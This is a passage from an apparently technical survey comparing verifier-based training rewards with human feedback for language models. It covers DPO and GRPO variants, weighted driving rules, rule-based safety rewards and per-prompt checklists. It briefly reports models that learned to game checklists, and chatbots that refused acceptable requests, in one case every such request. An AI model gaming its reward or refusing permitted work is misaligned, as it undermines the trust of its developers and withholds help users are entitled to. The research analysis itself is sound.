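| 14, 4, 3 | none | 1.41, −0.60, −0.81 |

GRPO makes B more probable when it is nearly as good as A and less probable when it is nearly as bad as C. But it loses the overall size of the gaps between scores, because it divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 14, 13 and 12 give the same advantages as scores of 14, 8 and 2, and two answers with unequal scores always get advantages of 1 and −1. Lanchantin and colleagues use a version without the division, which keeps the size of the gaps.

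A pair also omits how high the two scores were. A win by 14 to 13 looks the same as a win by 2 to 1. Viano, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) that DPO's contrast between two answers makes sense only if one is good and the other poor. If both are good, the model should imitate both, and if both are poor, it should avoid both. DPO cannot distinguish these cases. It can also make both answers in a pair less probable and shift the probability to answers outside the training data.

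### Grave and trivial violations

A plain count treats every specification as equally important. Three more formulas from the driving rules of Yang and colleagues show where this leads:

- $\Phi_7$: if the traffic light or the left-turn light is ever green, the car must at some point do something other than stop.
- $\Phi_{10}$: whenever the traffic light is green, the car must do something other than stop, either then or later.
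- $\Phi_{14}$: the car must never drive straight on while a pedestrian is ahead of it.

Suppose one controller's only fault is that it drives straight at a pedestrian. It breaks $\Phi_{14}$ and scores 14. Another controller waits at a traffic light forever, even when it is green. It breaks $\Phi_7$ and $\Phi_{10}$ and scores 13. The count ranks the first controller higher, so DPO would train the model to favor driving at a pedestrian over holding up traffic.

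Overlapping rules give some violations extra weight that nobody chose. For example, $\Phi_{15}$ forbids turning right at a stop sign while a car is coming from the left. A controller that does this also breaks $\Phi_5$, $\Phi_9$ and $\Phi_{11}$, so it loses four points for one hazard. $\Phi_5$ already forbids everything that $\Phi_{11}$ and $\Phi_{15}$ forbid, so deleting those two formulas would not change which controllers are fully compliant, but it could change the ranking of the others.

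The simplest repair is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies specification $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that specification. If $\Phi_{14}$ has a weight of 5 and the other 14 rules have a weight of 1, the dangerous controller scores 14 out of 19 and the stationary one scores 17. Developers can choose the weights by hand, let a language model assign them, or fit them to human choices.

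Any weight also sets how many minor violations count as much as one serious violation. At a weight of 5, a controller with six trivial faults still ranks below the one that drives at the pedestrian. To rule this out, $\Phi_{14}$ needs a weight of at least 15, which is more than all the other rules combined. This imbalance is harmless for DPO, because only the order matters. But in GRPO the weights feed directly into the reward, and one very heavy specification can make the differences among the rest negligible.

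A priority ordering avoids exchange rates between rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes one used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, so driving slightly over the speed limit is a smaller violation than driving at twice the limit. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. No number of violations of lower-priority rules can then outweigh a violation of a higher-priority one.

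The priority order need not rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which rules 1 and 2 both have priority over rules 3 and 4, but neither has priority over the other. If one answer breaks only rule 1 and another breaks rules 2 and 3, the rulebook leaves the two answers unordered, while counting violations would rank the first answer higher. A priority order therefore tends to give fewer preference pairs than a count, but each pair reflects a judgement that somebody has made.

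Yang and colleagues cite this rulebook as a possible source of driving specifications. Their own ranking leaves the priorities out.

### Putting the gap back into DPO

Weights and priorities can correct the order of two answers, but DPO still ignores the distance between them. Viano and colleagues change the loss function so that it takes the distance into account. Each pair in their data comes with a rating gap $\Delta_{\hat r}$, an estimate of how much better the preferred answer is. Their method RDPO (rating DPO) subtracts this gap inside the loss:

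$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the model's lead for the preferred answer, $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ in the earlier notation. The parameter $\beta_1$ is set lower when the ratings are more trusted, which gives them more influence. If the rating is the share of specifications satisfied, and $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1, the loss for A over B in the example is 0.63 and the loss for A over C is 0.99. The model has to separate A and C further to bring the loss down.

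A variant, ML-RDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty:

$$\frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - \beta\,\Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

The constant $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings. This penalty also grows if the model's lead becomes too large. That might suit a deterministic verifier, since plain DPO keeps widening the lead without limit. In principle, training with this penalty could also include tied answers, whose rating gap is zero, to keep the model from favouring one of them.

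Viano and colleagues prove that accurate gaps can greatly reduce the data needed. Known guarantees for learning from rankings alone require a number of pairs that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, while with ratings the growth is only polynomial. This may be because large reward leads take a great many comparisons to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and a lead of 8 wins 99.97%. With a deterministic verifier, direct comparisons could never distinguish the two, because a lead of one specification already wins every time.

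Viano and colleagues fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters and tested each on two benchmarks of open-ended prompts. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons with DPO and other methods, and second or third in the rest. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO's performance barely declined at $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but deteriorated quickly at $\beta_1 = 0.025$. This is only indirect evidence about verifiers, because the ratings came from an LLM grader and another language model judged the results. A verifier can count exactly how many more requirements one output meets than another, but how well that gap measures quality depends on how the requirements are weighted.

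In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) train models to write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a chip design to expose its faults. They use a simulator to score each testbench by coverage, the share of the design it exercises, averaged over three kinds of coverage. They then multiply $\beta$ by the normalised gap between the two scores in each pair. If the gap is again the share of specifications, A over C is weighted 11 times as heavily as A over B at the start of training.

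Models trained this way reached higher coverage than models trained with standard DPO or supervised fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that the gap is useful, but the comparison is hard to repeat because it used a proprietary dataset. The score's weighting is also a problem, because functional coverage makes up a third of it, and Nadimi and colleagues caution that their functional coverage results show only that a model can write coverage definitions that compile.

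### Ranks against graded rewards

*TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO using the same verifier, a model checker. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open 20-billion-parameter model, to write system descriptions in TLA+, a formal language that companies such as Amazon use to check the design of cloud services. TLA+ users call these descriptions specifications, but here they are the model's outputs.

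A program sorted each output into one of four tiers. Bronze outputs fail to parse. Silver outputs parse but do not pass the model checker TLC, and gold outputs pass it. For diamond, the program also makes a small change to the property that the output claims to satisfy, and TLC must then find a violation. This excludes properties that are always true and so say nothing about the system. The table shows how many of 30 held-out problems each model solved at the diamond tier:

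| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 (13.3%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 6 (20%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with repair tasks | 9 (30%) |

Spencer and colleagues compare their 30% with a baseline of 8.6%, the average TLC pass rate of 25 untuned open models on a different set of 26 problems. The model they trained started from zero.

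The gap between DPO's 20% and GRPO's 30% is weak evidence about the effect of using ranks. DPO learned from 343 pairs, collected once, with ties broken arbitrarily, so some pairs taught the model to prefer one of two equally ranked outputs. GRPO had a graded reward, which rose by 0.1 from bronze to silver, 0.3 from silver to gold and 0.6 from gold to diamond. It also trained on new outputs at each of its 160 steps, and on a different task, repairing broken descriptions. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and so could chance. Even if GRPO solved the same six problems as DPO and three more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided difference one time in four.

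The repair tasks were meant to address a problem in earlier GRPO runs. Every output in those runs hit the length limit and earned the lowest reward, so all the advantages were zero and the reward's finer grades had no effect.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, came closer to a controlled test. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and with GRPO, using the same prompts and short verification scripts. They ran each method from two starting points, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after a further round of ordinary DPO. IFEval is Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, and IFBench is a newer one with constraints that were not in the training.

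| Starting point | Benchmark | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | IFBench | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| After ordinary DPO | IFEval | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| After ordinary DPO | IFBench | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO beat DPO in all four comparisons, by nine to ten points on IFEval and by one to three on IFBench. But the DPO pairs contained less information than a compliance ranking would. Each prompt had up to five constraints, and the preferred answer had to satisfy all of them while the other failed at least one. The answers came from five other models, which satisfied every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and mostly on the same easy ones. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. DPO therefore had few hard prompts to train on. Ranking by the number of constraints satisfied would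 have added pairs without a fully correct answer, such as one that satisfied four constraints over one that satisfied two. GRPO's reward was a weighted sum over the constraints, so it gave partial credit, and it was computed on the model's own current answers.

That last difference may matter more than the rank. Lanchantin and colleagues tested it separately by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two ways. Offline DPO used answers the model had written before training, while online DPO paired new answers from the current model at every step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.4% before training to 53.7% with offline DPO, and to between 58% and 59% with both online DPO and GRPO. Updating the model that writes the answers only every 100 steps worked just as well as updating it at every step.

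The mathematics verifier gave only pass or fail, so DPO lost no information about how far apart two answers scored. Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison on open-ended prompts, where a reward model gave each answer a numerical score. GRPO used these scores directly, while DPO used them only to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt.

| Benchmark and judge | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
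|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

Online DPO did better than GRPO on three of the four measures, although it didn't use the size of the gaps between scores. Pairing the best and worst answers probably helped, because those pairs have the widest gaps. The scores came from a reward model, and counts of satisfied specifications might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that much of GRPO's lead in the other two experiments came from fresh answers. They also suggest that fresh answers could easily improve DPO-AF, which trained for 200 epochs on the same 3,000 pairs.

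### Feedback on single tokens

A counterexample or a compiler error also shows where an output goes wrong, which neither a rank nor a score can show. In *RLSF* (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback), Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) used this information to give each token a reward. The method is now part of the history of verifier rewards, but its comparisons are still useful.

One task was to translate line-by-line English descriptions into C++. A compiler marked the faulty lines, and a test suite measured the share $r$ of tests passed. Tokens in faulty lines earned a reward of 0 and all others earned $1 + r$, with $r = 0$ if the program did not compile. After supervised fine-tuning, 11.3% of CodeGemma-2B's programs compiled, and the average share of tests passed was 9.9%. Training with these rewards raised the figures to 64.0% and 41.3%.

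Jha and colleagues also trained the model with a single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole program. It reached 54.9% on compiling and 24.7% on tests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of token-level feedback, because the single reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token rewards also included the test results. The token-level model's advantage on tests may come from those test results.

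Their chemistry experiments are a better comparison, since the single reward there reflected the same kinds of check as the token rewards. The model had to write molecules as strings of symbols, and software checked the syntax and some basic chemistry. The table gives the share of outputs from Mistral-7B that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Single reward | Token rewards |
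|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a molecule from a description | 1.1% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 7.2% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Find the starting materials for a product | 23.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |

Token rewards helped on all three tasks, including with a second model. Their ability to locate errors may be only part of the reason. In the starting-materials task, 98% of outputs were already valid under the single reward, so there were few syntax errors to locate, and a missing atom led to a penalty for the whole output under either reward scheme. Token rewards also change the total reward an output earns, which could affect training by itself.

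The clearest gain was on the task the model solved least often, the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Llama-2-7B solved 1% of the test games before this training, 1% after training with a single reward, and 26% after training with token rewards. When almost every attempt fails, almost every attempt gets the same single reward, but feedback on individual steps can still separate a better attempt from a worse one. None of these experiments included a model trained on ranks, which would have had the same problem because failed attempts would tie.

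### When a rank is enough

A rank is enough if the specifications are about equally serious, the answers to a prompt usually differ in score, and the pairs come from a recent copy of the model. Under these conditions, no experiment so far shows a clear loss from ignoring the size of the score differences. If one violation is much worse than another, the ranking needs weights or priorities before anyone forms pairs, because no later step can correct a wrong order. If nearly every answer fails, the raw verdicts are much more useful than the rank, especially if they show where an answer fails.

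Unlike a file of preference pairs, a record of the fifteen verdicts on each answer lets developers later compute new weights, a graded reward or a different ranking without running the model checker again. The verdicts take up 15 bits per answer.

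## Do compliance scores train a model better than human feedback?

A fair test would train two copies of one model with the same algorithm, on the same prompts and the same sampled answers, and change only the source of the ranking. If the answers also differ, one copy may do better because it learned from better answers. The final measure has to be independent of both rankings, since a model has an advantage when it is tested on the same 15 traffic rules it learned from, or judged by the same raters whose choices it learned from.

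*Rubricon* (2026) comes close to this design. It presents a method for generating rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *Rubricon* trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 medical prompts, once with rewards from its own rubrics and once with rewards from a rival generator's, and kept everything else the same. It then graded both versions on 500 other prompts, using criteria that physicians had written. Replacing one set of rubrics with human comparisons would make this a test of human feedback. Even then, a model could raise its score by learning the grader's habits, because the same grader applied the criteria in training and in the final test.

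Nobody appears to have published a test that compares training on a model checker's rankings with training on human rankings. The driving experiment would be easy to extend into one. Driving instructors could rank the answers that Yang and colleagues collected, and researchers could train a second copy of Llama-2 on those rankings. Collisions in the simulator would be a reasonable final measure, since neither ranking is based on them. For now, the evidence comes from LLM graders.

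### Rules against human labels in safety training

In the closest test, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, once with human safety labels and once with written rules (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*).

Their policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it called for one of three responses to each request. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, for people who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges their distress and gently encourages them to seek help. All other requests should get a full answer, even if they look dangerous, such as a question about stealing a base in baseball.

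The rules use 21 propositions, yes/no statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user. The policy determines which propositions should be true for each type of response. A hard refusal, for example, must contain an apology and must not criticise the user. An LLM grader judges each proposition separately, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the score for that proposition. Five more scores give the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content.

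The compliance score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Mu and colleagues add it to the score of an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, based on human comparisons of helpfulness alone, $\phi_i$ is one of the numbers from the grader, and $w_i$ is its weight.

To fit the weights, a language model wrote four answers of different quality to each prompt. For a harmful request, these could be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules rank the four, and the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss over all pairs in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$:

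$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in\mathcal{D}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1, unlike in DPO. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a refusal that scolds the user and 1.6 to a polite one. With all weights at zero, the loss for this pair is 1 + 2.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. If the grader is certain that the first refusal scolds the user, a weight of −1.4 on that proposition lowers the first refusal's total to 0.6 and the loss to zero.

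Because the hinge loss includes the reward model's score, the fitted weights also correct that model's particular errors. The ranking only sets the weights. PPO then trains the chatbot on the total reward, so the size of each score matters.

For the comparison model, experienced annotators sampled four answers to each of the same prompts and rated them from 1 to 7. Their ratings became training data for the reward model, and their best answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Both chatbots therefore learned helpfulness from people, and only the safety data differed. A third chatbot had no safety data at all. The table gives the results of the human evaluation:

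| Safety data | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The first column is the share of answers without disallowed content, and the second is the share of acceptable requests that the model did not refuse. The model trained with human labels gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about one acceptable request in seven. The model trained with the rules gave a few unsafe answers and refused far fewer acceptable requests.

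F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares, treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Even the chatbot with no safety data scores higher on F1 than the one with human labels. Few companies would want to release that chatbot, because three automatic classifiers found disallowed content in 14% to 31% of its answers to 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. A developer who cares more about harm than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

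The evaluators were researchers on the team who did not know which model had written each answer. But they knew OpenAI's policy well, and the rules encode that policy. The human evaluation therefore measures how closely each chatbot follows the policy, and users may prefer something different.

The two methods score almost the same overall when outside classifiers grade the models' answers to public prompts. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as safe 98.8% of the human-label model's answers to the flagged prompts and 95.2% of the rule-based model's. XSTest is a public set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" There, the human-label model avoided needless refusals 95.5% of the time and the rule-based model 99.5%. Combining the two tests gives F1 scores of about 97.1 for human labels and 97.3 for rules.

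The larger gap in the human evaluation probably comes from borderline requests. Of the 283 acceptable requests in that evaluation, 198 came from XSTest. The moderation model had classified the other 85 as unsafe, but the evaluators considered them acceptable. If the human-label model refused XSTest prompts at its usual rate, it must have refused about 34 of these 85, compared with seven or eight for the rule-based model.

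The gap is partly due to how the team collected the human data. The first model trained on these data refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Annotators had rated many good refusals of harmful requests, but only a third of the acceptable requests came with a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by adding a refusal as a poor answer to every acceptable request, and the results above come from the repaired version. More careful collection might narrow the gap further. Rules are less prone to this problem because they are applied to whatever the model writes during training, so they penalise needless refusals directly.

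Experiments on a smaller chatbot help to separate the causes:

| Training of the smaller chatbot | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the annotators' best answers | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| The same, then PPO with human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic ideal answers | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| The same, then PPO with rules and reward model | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| The same, then PPO with rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% |

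(The appendix by Mu and colleagues appears to swap the two column headings, so the figures here follow their text.)

The two versions were nearly identical after fine-tuning alone, so the difference arose mostly in reinforcement learning, where the rewards differed. With larger weights that the team set by hand, the rule-based chatbot reached 98.6% on safety, close to the human-label version, and still avoided needless refusals 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the human-label version. The rules therefore did not simply trade safety for fewer refusals.

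The last row shows the ablation that dropped the reward model's score on safety prompts. Needless refusals rose from 6.3% to 8.7%, which could be chance. On these prompts the rules worked almost as well without human preferences, although the reward model still scored all the other prompts.

These figures come from an automatic measure that reuses the propositions from training, which may favour the rules. For the large chatbots, however, the measure ranked the three versions in the same order as the human evaluators did. The grader's errors are a greater limitation. Its judgments matched hand-made labels 93.6% of the time on average, but only 82.9% of the time on whether an answer fully complied with the request. Chatbots trained with smaller, less accurate graders refused more acceptable requests. The experiment therefore supports using rules with a capable LLM grader, but is only indirect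 evidence about using a formal verifier.

### Checklists against reward models

A refusal policy covers a narrow range of behaviour, so one team can write all the rules. For ordinary requests, the requirements change with every prompt, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a separate checklist for each prompt.

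Four small models each answered 130,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the answers to each prompt and listed the ways a response could fail. Each possible failure became a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'", the questions are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

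Showing the model imperfect answers helps because, given only the prompt, it tends to restate the prompt as a checklist. Training on those checklists gave scores two to three points lower on two of three benchmarks. Every checklist includes a fixed item on relevance and tone, which the team added after early models learned to game the checklists.

The same large model grades each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the item's score is the average of those grades. If a short program can check the item exactly, the item's score is instead the average of the model's score and the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. The compliance score is the weighted average of the item scores. For example, an answer that scores 100 for the word "dense" (weight 100) and 40 for its grammar (weight 75) gets (100 × 100 + 75 × 40) / 175, or about 74.

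Combining a program with a grader helps because they make different mistakes. When the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one answer was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100, and so did a large model grading without a checklist. With the checklist, the same model gave it 0.

For training, the team sampled two answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model to be improved. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, marked the answer with the higher compliance score as preferred, and trained with DPO. For comparison, they used two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred answer, and kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap in reward. The starting model, pool of prompts and algorithm were the same, but the selected pairs could differ.

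Five benchmarks measured the results. IFEval uses scripts to check simple instructions. FollowBench adds more and more constraints to a prompt, and the score used here is the share of prompts for which the model meets every constraint. InFoBench reports the share of individual requirements the model meets. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 model, and the score is the win rate.

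| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict check | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| IFEval, looser check | 75.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

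Only the checklists improved every score, though the gain on the strict IFEval check was negligible. They did best on the three benchmarks that count how many requirements a response meets, which is close to what they had trained the model to do. Skywork did clearly better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, which both use a judge to pick the better overall answer. Each signal did best on the tests most like it, so neither result comes from a neutral measure.

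The title's claim concerns reward models, and much less human judgment went into Skywork than the term might suggest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of every label in its 81,973 training pairs:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73% |

Even in the human share, few pairs come from people choosing directly between answers. In 6,709 of those pairs, the labels recorded whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. A fixed rule then marked refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones as preferred. Only the other 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, reflect human ratings of helpfulness. Any further human influence reaches Skywork indirectly, through ArmoRM. The two reward models are therefore less independent of each other than they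 appear, and the experiment cannot show that checklists beat human feedback.

The study provides better evidence about the value of writing requirements down. In another run, the same large model graded whole answers from 0 to 100 without a checklist, again averaged over 25 grades. Training on those grades gave 70.3 on FollowBench, 76.1 on InFoBench, 51.0 on Arena-Hard and 28.8 on AlpacaEval. All four scores were below the checklist results, and most were below the untrained model's. Because the grader was the same in both runs, the difference came from the checklists and their programs.

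The checklists' success in training did not come from better agreement with known preferences. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and its scores are the percentage of pairs that a method orders correctly:

| RewardBench category | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 80.7 | 89.9 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 71.4 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Reasoning | 88.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 |

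Skywork scored far higher in all three RewardBench categories, but training with it produced a worse model on three of the five benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful it is for training. A plausible reason is that RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer when the answers come from many sources, whereas training depends on useful differences between two answers from the same model. The checklists' low safety score is still a concern, and the team does not propose them as a replacement for safety training.

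### Human comments turned into requirements

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, makes a better-matched comparison with real human feedback. It trained two reward models on a collection of answers for which annotators had given both preferences and written comments. The first model learned from the preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. For the second, a language model turned the comments into yes/no requirements, such as whether code is readable. Wang and colleagues kept only requirements that all the annotators of an answer had raised in similar terms, and trained the second model to predict whether an answer meets a given requirement.

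Each reward model then trained a copy of Qwen3-32B with GRPO:

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Preferences | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Requirements | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |

All three benchmarks use open-ended prompts and a language model as judge, so they do not favour training on requirements the way IFEval does. The lead on Arena-Hard is well outside the margin of error. But the two reward models differed in base model and scoring method as well as training data. The one trained on requirements reasoned step by step before each verdict, while the one trained on preferences produced a score immediately. Step-by-step reasoning alone could explain much of the gain.

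Wang and colleagues also built a requirement model without the reasoning, on the same 70-billion-parameter base as the preference model. They tested both on choosing the better of two answers, but did not use this pair to train matching chatbots. The requirement model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, against 78.5 for the preference model, and 76.3 on JudgeBench, against 68.9. The researchers had picked a suitable requirement for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the requirement model's scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. On an eight-billion-parameter base, the requirement model led by only about one point on each benchmark.

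Some of the chosen requirements are odd. The one for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with correct reasoning. It may have been picked because it scored best of several that were tried, which would inflate the result.

Both signals in this experiment came from people, so it suggests that human feedback may train a model better when expressed as specific requirements than as an overall preference. It does not show that a program can do without human feedback.

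### What checkers catch and what raters value

A fluent answer may win an overall preference judgment despite missing a requirement. Checking each requirement separately reveals the omission. On FollowBench, the checklists helped most with constraints on content. One prompt asks how economic data might affect interest rates and adds that the answer should also consider inflation. The untrained model met all such constraints in 60.0% of cases. Checklists raised this to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8% and ArmoRM to 58.4%.

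People overlook requirements too. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The rules for soft refusals cover this case with a proposition about whether the answer provides resources. An annotator could have followed the same rule only if the instructions had mentioned it and the annotator had remembered it each time.

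Other qualities are hard to put in a list. Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for tasks such as writing a good essay. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, argue that separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, especially when all the candidates are strong. For example, an essay can contain a thesis, three arguments and a conclusion and still be unpersuasive. They therefore combine the scores from a rubric and from programs with a grade for the whole answer.

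Their results on RewardBench v2 show a similar division of strengths. The table compares their combined score, with a language model of 35 billion parameters as the grader, and a later Skywork reward model with eight billion:

| Category | Combined score | Skywork v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 71.0 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Factuality | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 96.7 |
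| Focus | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Overall | 85.1 | 84.1 |

The combined score was ahead on precise instructions and mathematics, where requirements are easiest to state, and well behind on focus. Its overall lead of one point suggests that the gap in agreement from the 2025 checklist experiment has largely closed. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also reports better agreement with human preferences than strong reward models. Its rubrics compare two answers directly and adapt to the pair, which is closer to how a rater works. Neither result comes from a matched training test against human feedback.

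Rubrics for long research reports still often fail to predict which report people prefer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes models that write a new rubric for each question. These rubrics predicted people's choices better than general rubrics written by humans. But even after the models were trained on human preferences, their rubrics picked the preferred report only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

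The most direct comparison of the two kinds of judgment comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group from the one behind DPO-AF, asked 51 lawyers to assess work on 30 legal tasks. A language model had written each piece after being told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. On some tasks the lawyers scored each piece against a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they chose the better of two pieces.

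The direct choices matched the intended quality much better than the rubric scores did. They favoured the piece from the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. When the researchers pooled all judgments on a task, the resulting order had an average correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for direct choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Language models that did the same grading also did better with direct choices.

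The rubrics missed much of the difference in quality because about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons ended in a tie. An excellent memo and an intermediate one can both earn the point for mentioning the relevant clause, even though the excellent memo analyses it far better. Weighting the criteria differently cannot fix this if no criterion measures the difference.

Some of what raters appear to value beyond any checklist may be length. The better pieces of legal work were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed which piece was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. Without that share, direct choices would favour the better piece about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This overcorrects if thorough legal work has to be longer, and rubric scores may also depend on length. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for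 length similarly cuts Skywork's lead over the checklists from 8.6 points to 4.4.

Yang, Chen and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgment. They have released the data and suggest training one reward model on the rubric scores and another on the direct choices, then comparing the two on tasks not used to train either. The experiment would be small, with only 30 tasks, but both signals would come from the same pool of experts.

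## How much cheaper is automatic checking?

Once a verifier is running, it can label answers for a tiny fraction of what people charge. But preparing it costs money, so automatic checking is cheaper only above a certain number of labels, which can be higher than the 3,000 pairs in the driving experiment.

### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the extra fixed cost of automatic checking. This is the cost of writing the specifications, building any world model and testing the checker, minus what a human labelling project would spend on its own preparations. Let $c_h$ be the cost of one more label from a person and $c_a$ the cost of one more from the checker. The two methods cost the same at

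$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_h - c_a}$$

labels, and every label after that saves $c_h - c_a$.

Human labelling needs preparation too. Mu and colleagues point out that researchers have to write instructions precise enough for different annotators to reach the same judgement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, gave a language model the annotators' guidelines word for word, so $F$ was close to zero. A set of LTL formulas with a world model costs much more to add.

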